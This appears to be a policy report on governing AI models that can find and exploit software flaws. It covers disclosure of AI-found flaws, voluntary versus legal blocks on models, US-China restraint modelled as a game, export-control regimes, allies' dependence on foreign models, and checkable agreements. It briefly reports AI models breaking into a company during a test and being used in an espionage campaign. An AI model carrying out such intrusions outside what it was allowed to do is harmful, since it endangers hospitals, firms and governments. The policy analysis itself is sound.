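| Relations with companies and allies | An American maker with customers in allied countries | Disclosure |

AI matters most for the third row. If the chance that somebody else finds the flaw in a given month is *r*, the chance that somebody finds it within a year is 1 − (1 − *r*)^12. That is about 11 per cent if *r* is 1 per cent, and 46 per cent if *r* is 5 per cent. Nobody has a reliable figure for *r*, but AI tools have probably raised it, since they let many more people search the same code.

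To help judge whether criminals could find the flaw, the board could have testers run the best open-weight model on the program several times. If the model finds the flaw, criminals can find it too, and the government should tell the maker immediately. If it doesn't, the case for keeping the flaw secret is stronger, but only for a while. With a lead time of only months, an annual review would come too late, so the board should review its decision whenever a much better open-weight model comes out.

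In this example, the board should disclose even if the open-weight model fails. A flaw that needs no login and exposes hospitals is too dangerous to leave open for the sake of one ministry, especially when the NSA has a human source there. The answer might be different if the program ran almost entirely on foreign military systems.

Who could learn of the flaw also depends on where the analyst's copy of Mythos 5 ran. If it ran inside a government facility, no one outside the government has to know about the flaw. If it ran on Anthropic's servers, the company might hold a record of the prompts and answers, and a thief who got into those records could learn of the flaw without finding it independently.

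The process is also too slow for the number of flaws AI can find. The government disclosed 39 flaws through it in the 2023 fiscal year, according to a summary from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Project Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in under two months. If agencies contested 1,000 flaws and the board spent ten minutes on each, the reviews would take about 167 hours, or four working weeks. A better rule would be to disclose AI-found flaws automatically unless an agency asked to keep a particular flaw secret and gave its reasons.

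The June order doesn't mention the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, so it is unclear whether an agency that finds a flaw while testing a company's model has to submit it to the process, or whether a report to Gold Eagle could end up before the board. The National Cyber Director could settle both questions in a page of public guidance. If the share of submitted flaws that agencies keep secret rose after they got access to new models, Congress would have reason to suspect that the government was using flaws found in testing for its own hacking.

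### Voluntary testing and a legal power to block

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the current scheme voluntary "in name only". A developer can legally refuse to take part, but it knows that BIS can send it a letter like the one Anthropic received, and that the government is a large customer. The realistic alternative is therefore a law that lets officials block a dangerous model openly and under stated conditions.

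| | Voluntary framework | Statutory power to block |
|---|---|---|
| Time to set up | About two months in 2026 | Probably a year or more |
| Speed in an emergency | Fast if the company agrees | Fast if the law allows temporary orders |
| Coverage | Closed models from willing developers | Whatever the law covers |
| Evidence | Classified tests, with no duty to publish findings | Written findings, if the law requires them |
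| Appeal | No right under the order | Court review |
| Main risk of abuse | Pressure that leaves no record | Formal power over every developer |

Speed is the best argument for the voluntary approach. Agencies were testing models and approving partners within weeks of the order, while Congress was still debating. Officials can change a classified threshold when models improve, without waiting for new legislation. Companies may also be more willing to show an unfinished model to testers they trust than to a regulator with power to ban it.

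The biggest weakness is the lack of an appeal. The order expressly creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. If an official asks a company to hold back a model and the company agrees, there may be no formal decision for a court to review. Customers who lose access are worse off still, since they may never learn that officials made the request.

Favouritism is also harder to detect without published reasons, because a company can't prove whether officials treated it fairly or punished it. A federal judge had temporarily blocked part of the Pentagon's action against Anthropic in their dispute over military uses of the company's models. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) argues on behalf of Protect Democracy that such a government shouldn't be trusted blindly.

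A future administration could also use a statute's blocking power against a company it disliked, and judges tend to defer to the government on national security. Large developers might shape the rules to suit themselves.

Short deadlines and divided powers would limit these dangers. The law could let officials hold back a model for 14 days on preliminary evidence, and extend the hold only if an independent assessor found that the model gave attackers an ability they couldn't get elsewhere. The developer would get written reasons, with any secret evidence in an annex that a judge could read in private. An official outside the NSA and Cyber Command would make the decision. In June, CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards and the Commerce Department lifted its restriction within 18 days, so a limit of about a month is realistic.

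Until Congress passes such a law, the administration could record each request to delay or change a model, the reason for it, and the company's answer, and give this record to the intelligence committees. The record would show whether any company had refused a request and released its model anyway. If none had after a year of requests, Congress could reasonably treat the scheme as a licensing system and write rules for it.

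## Coordinating controls between countries

A country that restricts a hacking model delays attackers only until a developer in another country releases an equally capable one. In 2026, that developer was nearly always in the United States or China. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index in which the 50 top-ranked foundation models (large general-purpose models) all come from those two countries. A lasting control therefore requires two rival governments to restrict their models at the same time, and the countries that depend on those models have little say.

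### Two suppliers

Suppose countries A and B each have one developer whose model can break into well-defended networks, and nobody else has such a model. Each government can restrict its developer's model or allow its release to everyone. Attackers do 6 units of harm to each country if either country releases its model, and no more if both do. Release also brings in foreign customers, who are worth 4 units to a country that releases alone, or 2 units to each country if both release.

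| | B restricts | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A restricts** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −6, B: −2 |
| **A releases** | A: −2, B: −6 | A: −4, B: −4 |

If A expects B to restrict, A should restrict too, because 0 is better than −2. If A expects B to release, the harm will happen anyway, so A may as well release and take its share of the customers. Mutual restraint and mutual release are therefore both stable, and the outcome depends on whether each country trusts the other to restrict. If *h* is the harm to each country and *g* is the value of the customers, A does better by restricting only if it thinks B's chance of restricting is above *g*/(2*h* − *g*), which is 50 per cent here.

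A bigger market makes restraint harder. If the customers are worth 8 units, a country that releases alone gets 2, more than the 0 it would get from mutual restraint. Each country then releases regardless of what it expects the other to do, and both end up at −2. In a single round, mutual restraint is stable only if *g* is smaller than *h*.

But new models arrive every few months, so governments face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose the customers are worth 8 units and A restricts its models until it learns that B has released one, then releases all of them. B gains 2 in the round when it breaks the agreement and loses 2 in every later round. If B values each round at *δ* times the one before, it does better by keeping the agreement when *δ* is at least 0.5. If A takes an extra round to notice the breach, B gains 2 in each of two rounds, and *δ* has to be at least 0.71. Slow detection therefore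 makes an agreement harder to keep. Everyone can see when a developer publishes model weights, but a sale to a friendly intelligence service could stay secret for years.

The real suppliers are less evenly matched, because Chinese models are behind. An American restriction can therefore cause a delay of several months without China's help. Chinese restraint would lengthen the delay, but China would give up more than the United States, because its developers publish weights partly to win users abroad. Beijing's view of the harm could change, and Woodward and Rogoyski cite analysts who think China might restrict its models if attackers used them against Chinese interests.

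The two governments have also restricted different things. The American order of June closed hosted models to foreigners, while China's Announcement No. 48 would leave hosted access open and make publishing weights easy. Each country could claim to have a control while attackers used whichever route the other had left open. In October 2026, China's commerce ministry also told reporters it would make technology exports easier for joint projects among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. The control could therefore help China attract partners as well as limit risk.

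### Wassenaar and smaller groups

Countries could most obviously agree on a common control through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which already has an entry for intrusion software. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* explains that members must maintain effective national export controls and that they make decisions by consensus, so one objection can block a new entry. The 42 members listed in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) include the United States, most of Europe, India, Japan, South Korea and Russia. China is not a member, and neither is Israel, a centre of the spyware industry.

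Russia vetoed several proposed additions to the lists in 2025, according to SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*. The changes the chair highlighted that December concerned goods such as lasers, cameras, seabed survey equipment and parachutes. Members normally meet once a year to approve changes, and their next meeting was due in December 2026. Even without a veto, a country that proposed a new AI entry just after a meeting could wait a year for a decision, which is longer than closed models' recent lead over open-weight ones.

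A smaller group of like-minded states can move faster. SIPRI reports that a growing number of governments, and the EU, have adopted controls on the items that Russia blocked. They don't need Russia's consent, but each needs a national law that lets it control items outside the Wassenaar lists. WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024) describes an earlier discussion of a "Wassenaar minus one" that would leave Russia out, though Russia was still a member a year later.

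A Western group would have a different weakness in controlling AI models. America's allies produce almost none of the leading models, and the group could not stop a Chinese release. It could still prevent a customer refused in one member country from buying the same access in another, and agree in advance which foreign defenders would keep access to a restricted model. Woodward and Rogoyski compare modern controls with COCOM, the Cold War committee through which Western governments coordinated limits on exports to the Soviet bloc. COCOM restricted machines and blueprints, whereas the June directive restricted a running service. A customs officer can inspect a machine, but a common control on a service would depend on companies in every member country checking their customers in the same way.

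### The Pall Mall Process and UN norms

France and Britain launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to deal with the trade in commercial hacking tools and services, including spyware, software vulnerabilities and hackers for hire. It produced a non-binding code, published by the UK government as *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025). The French Foreign Ministry's *Pall Mall Process* (2025) reports that 45 states and international organisations attended the Paris conference where governments presented the code. According to Panagiotopoulos's *Can the Pall Mall Process curb spyware abuse* (2026), 27 countries had signed it by July 2026. British intelligence estimates that about 100 countries have bought such tools, so most of the buyers have not signed the code.

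The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026) cites a Ukrainian study that found little evidence of changed behaviour in any country that signed the states' code. Paulus (2025), in *Tackling the Proliferation of Cyber Intrusion Capabilities*, thought that the code laid the groundwork for strong action but that much remained to be done. The organisers have begun work on a second code, for industry (Center for Cybersecurity Policy, *Next phase of Pall Mall Process begins*), but The Record reports criticism that the companies taking part are not the ones causing concern.

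The process could be useful for AI tools that companies sell as hacking products, since governments could refuse to buy from sellers that ignore the code. It would help much less with a general-purpose model that a developer gives away, because nobody is selling an intrusion tool.

The United Nations includes more countries, but its commitments are weaker. In 2015, a UN group of government experts agreed on 11 voluntary norms for state behaviour in cyberspace, and the General Assembly called on all members to follow them. Under the norms, states should try to prevent the spread of malicious software and techniques, encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities, and not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful attacks. In July 2025, UN members agreed to create a permanent forum to discuss these issues.

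The main advantage of the UN norms on state behavior in cyberspace is that the United States, China and Russia have all accepted them. If attackers were using a model hosted in China against an Indian hospital, India could ask Beijing to have the account closed, citing the norm that states should not knowingly let their territory be used for such attacks. But the norms have no inspectors or penalties. They also do not ban espionage, so a state could run a campaign like the one Anthropic found in 2025 without clearly breaking any of them.

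### What revocable access costs allies

The June directive cut off allies and adversaries alike. Woodward and Rogoyski report that France's president, Emmanuel Macron, publicly objected that European governments could not rely on models that another country might withdraw overnight. They argue that this dependence is itself a security problem. As AI becomes more useful for defending networks, a country that rents it from abroad relies on a foreign government not to withdraw it. That country could lose its best defensive tools while attackers could still use open-weight models, stolen accounts or jailbreaks.

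In their view, ordinary supplier problems are easier to manage than government restrictions on access. A company can plan for a provider's breakdown, but in June the provider could not legally restore the service. A government can also restore access selectively and ask for something in return. The United Arab Emirates accepted limits on technology cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with the United States.

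Some see a precedent in satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. To avoid depending on GPS, Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, Galileo, GLONASS and BeiDou. Europe did so even though it had been allied with the United States for decades, because no American assurance of access could be fully credible.

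Few countries can copy that solution for AI. Britain has strong researchers and respected security agencies, but its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws only about 5 megawatts. A single cluster for training a leading model draws 25 to 35 times as much. Britain is paying for public computing power, testing and a national open-weight model, but it doesn't claim in its official documents that it will match the leaders. Japan is paying for a limited domestic fallback. Across the national AI programmes in one index, about 70 per cent of projects have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American.

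Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend several layers of protection:

- **Negotiated guarantees.** Governments should seek published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies if access ends.
- **Local computing power.** A country should be able to run models for its government and critical infrastructure on machines it controls. They put the cost at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.
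- **Open-weight fallbacks.** Important users should have two independent suppliers, preferably in different producer countries, plus an open-weight model stored locally. They should regularly practise switching to it.
- **Regional pooling.** Small states can share computing centres that none could afford alone.
- **People and basic security.** Countries need staff who can test and run models, and they should keep paying for patching, monitoring and careful handling of passwords.

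The fallback is affordable for a government, but not for a small company. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to serve Kimi K3, although about eight are enough to hold its weights. At the November rental price for Nvidia's B300, 64 chips would cost about $4 million a year. A country that wanted to be safe from a foreign cut-off would have to keep the chips on its own territory.

The guarantees look like the weakest layer. If allies built Galileo because they could not fully trust American assurances about GPS, they have little reason to trust similar ones about AI. A guarantee would still be useful if it named the allied defenders who would keep access and required notice before a cut-off. Officials would then have to justify the decision to an ally beforehand, rather than cutting off access without warning.

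Woodward and Rogoyski answer three objections to their argument. One is that allies need not fear export controls on software because such controls always leak, as the encryption controls did. They reply that a control can fail slowly, and a country could suffer real harm if it went months without the best models. Another objection is that AI hacking ability may level off, which would make an older model good enough. In August they thought it unwise to plan on that, and OpenAI models have since broken into AISI's hardest range, which makes a levelling off look even less likely.

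The third objection is that June was an aberration, since the United States restored access within weeks. They expect governments that have shown a power works to use it again. Washington approved individual customers over the summer, which supports this view, but it has not repeated the worldwide cut-off. They acknowledge that they are generalising from a single case and that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings. The immediate loss to most allies from a cut-off is therefore likely to be modest, but it will grow as attacks depend more on abilities that only the best models have.

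They advise the United States and China to publish their criteria and to give allied defenders priority when restricting everyone else. They also suggest that producer and dependent states agree not to use access to models as a weapon against each other. No such agreement existed as of early December 2026.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts while China's team included political and foreign policy officials. Six months later, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks lapsed when the US administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic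 Complexities*.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart talks on AI (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). Officials had held the first session by 24 September, during Xi's visit to Washington (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Both governments then published short texts on what they had agreed. After the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, most of the news about AI came from remarks to the press.

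| Date | Commitment | Who put it on record |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | A regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another session by November | Both governments, in writing |
| September 2026 | A communication channel for AI incidents | Both governments, in writing |
| November 2026 | Coordination to keep AI under human control | China's official account, as a proposal by Xi |
| November 2026 | Humans involved in any military decision made with AI | The US Treasury Secretary, on television |
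| November 2026 | Some form of guardrails | Trump, in remarks without details |

The U.S. and Chinese texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) nearly match. The main difference is that the U.S. text has "super intelligence" where the Chinese one has "AI". The quoted passages don't mention export controls, define an incident or name the office that would take a call. They commit the two countries to talk but leave each free to release or restrict whatever it likes.

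The spoken commitments are harder to establish because reports of them differ. Thorbecke's December column *The AI arms race has a new front* quotes Trump on "joint guardrails", while BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) uses "minimum guardrails", possibly for the same thing. Xinhua's report of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), doesn't mention guardrails or military decisions. The claim that the two leaders agreed humans should be involved in military AI decisions comes from an interview with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He also said America's lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

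Any common ground was narrow. That same day, Trump told the wider meeting in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The American rule on Chinese companies' use of rented chips also took effect that day. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, found that the disputes over AI chips and export controls were unresolved.

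The governments also disagree about distillation. On 8 September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of copying American models on an industrial scale, The Next Web reported. Chinese officials had defended distillation in July as a standard technique, according to a Reuters report from November. This dispute makes it harder to agree on restraint. If Washington believes that Chinese models owe much of their skill to copying, it will see protecting its own models better as a surer way to keep its lead than relying on a promise from Beijing. Beijing may take demands to stop copying as an attempt to hold its companies back. Thorbecke (2026) notes in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, had warned that safety talks could become a new form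 of containment.

Some Chinese experts favour starting with limited cooperation. The newsletter aisafetychina quotes one who considers a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" but thinks countries share an interest in keeping hacking abilities from non-state groups. She suggests technical exchanges on testing, joint exercises and a way to communicate about incidents, partly because one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack.

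In July, OpenAI's models broke into another American company during a test. If they had reached a Chinese bank, Beijing might have taken it for an American operation. A useful call to Beijing would come within hours, identify the machines involved and confirm that someone had stopped the model. China would still have to decide whether to believe it, since a government caught hacking could also blame a runaway test. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two countries need to talk regularly before such a crisis. That would give each side at least some basis for judging the other's explanations.

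### Agreements that governments could check

It is hard for outsiders to check how anyone uses a model. A state can run a copy on isolated machines, and the resulting attack may look like the work of any skilled hacker. Investigators sometimes find traces, as Dream did when it linked DeepSeek, Kimi and Claude Code to the October attacks on firewalls. But a trace of a downloadable model doesn't identify the government or gang that used it. An agreement is therefore easier to check if it covers something that happens in public or that the other party would notice.

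| Promise | How another country could check it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Not to publish models above an agreed hacking ability | Download each new model and test it | Private sales and theft |
| To refuse certain customers | Open trial accounts and try to use the model | Resellers and borrowed accounts |
| To keep allied defenders connected | The defenders would notice a cut-off | A quiet switch to a weaker model |
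| To answer an incident channel | Make test calls | False answers |
| Not to exceed a limit on training compute | Compare chip sales, power use and satellite images | Better algorithms and scattered sites |
| To stop companies copying foreign models | Share providers' records of suspicious accounts | Copying spread over many accounts |
| To keep humans in military decisions | Almost no outside check | Nearly everything |

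A promise to keep humans involved would do little to limit hacking by AI systems, even if both countries kept it. The 2025 espionage campaign would have complied with such a rule, since people approved each major step. An agreement that named forbidden targets, such as hospitals or power grids, would be more useful. Investigators could confirm that an attack on such a target had happened, although they might not be able to prove who ordered it.

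Cloud providers' records could help identify who carried out an attack. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a letter from a group representing technology start-ups, which says that most people use even the largest open-weight models through cloud companies that can keep logs. After an attack, the victim's government could send the times and internet addresses involved, and the provider could say whether any account matched without handing over other customers' prompts. But a state would probably not let such a search expose its own intelligence service's account, so this would work best against criminals, whom both governments have reason to stop.

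The United States and China could most easily begin by testing published models, because neither would have to trust the other or reveal a secret. Each could run the same open-weight model on the same cyber range, with the same scaffold and computing budget, and compare the results. AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 a week after its release. The two countries could then agree on a level of ability at which developers should delay publication. If a developer ignored the delay, both governments would know within hours. Private models would need a separate agreement, and neither government has offered to let the other inspect them.
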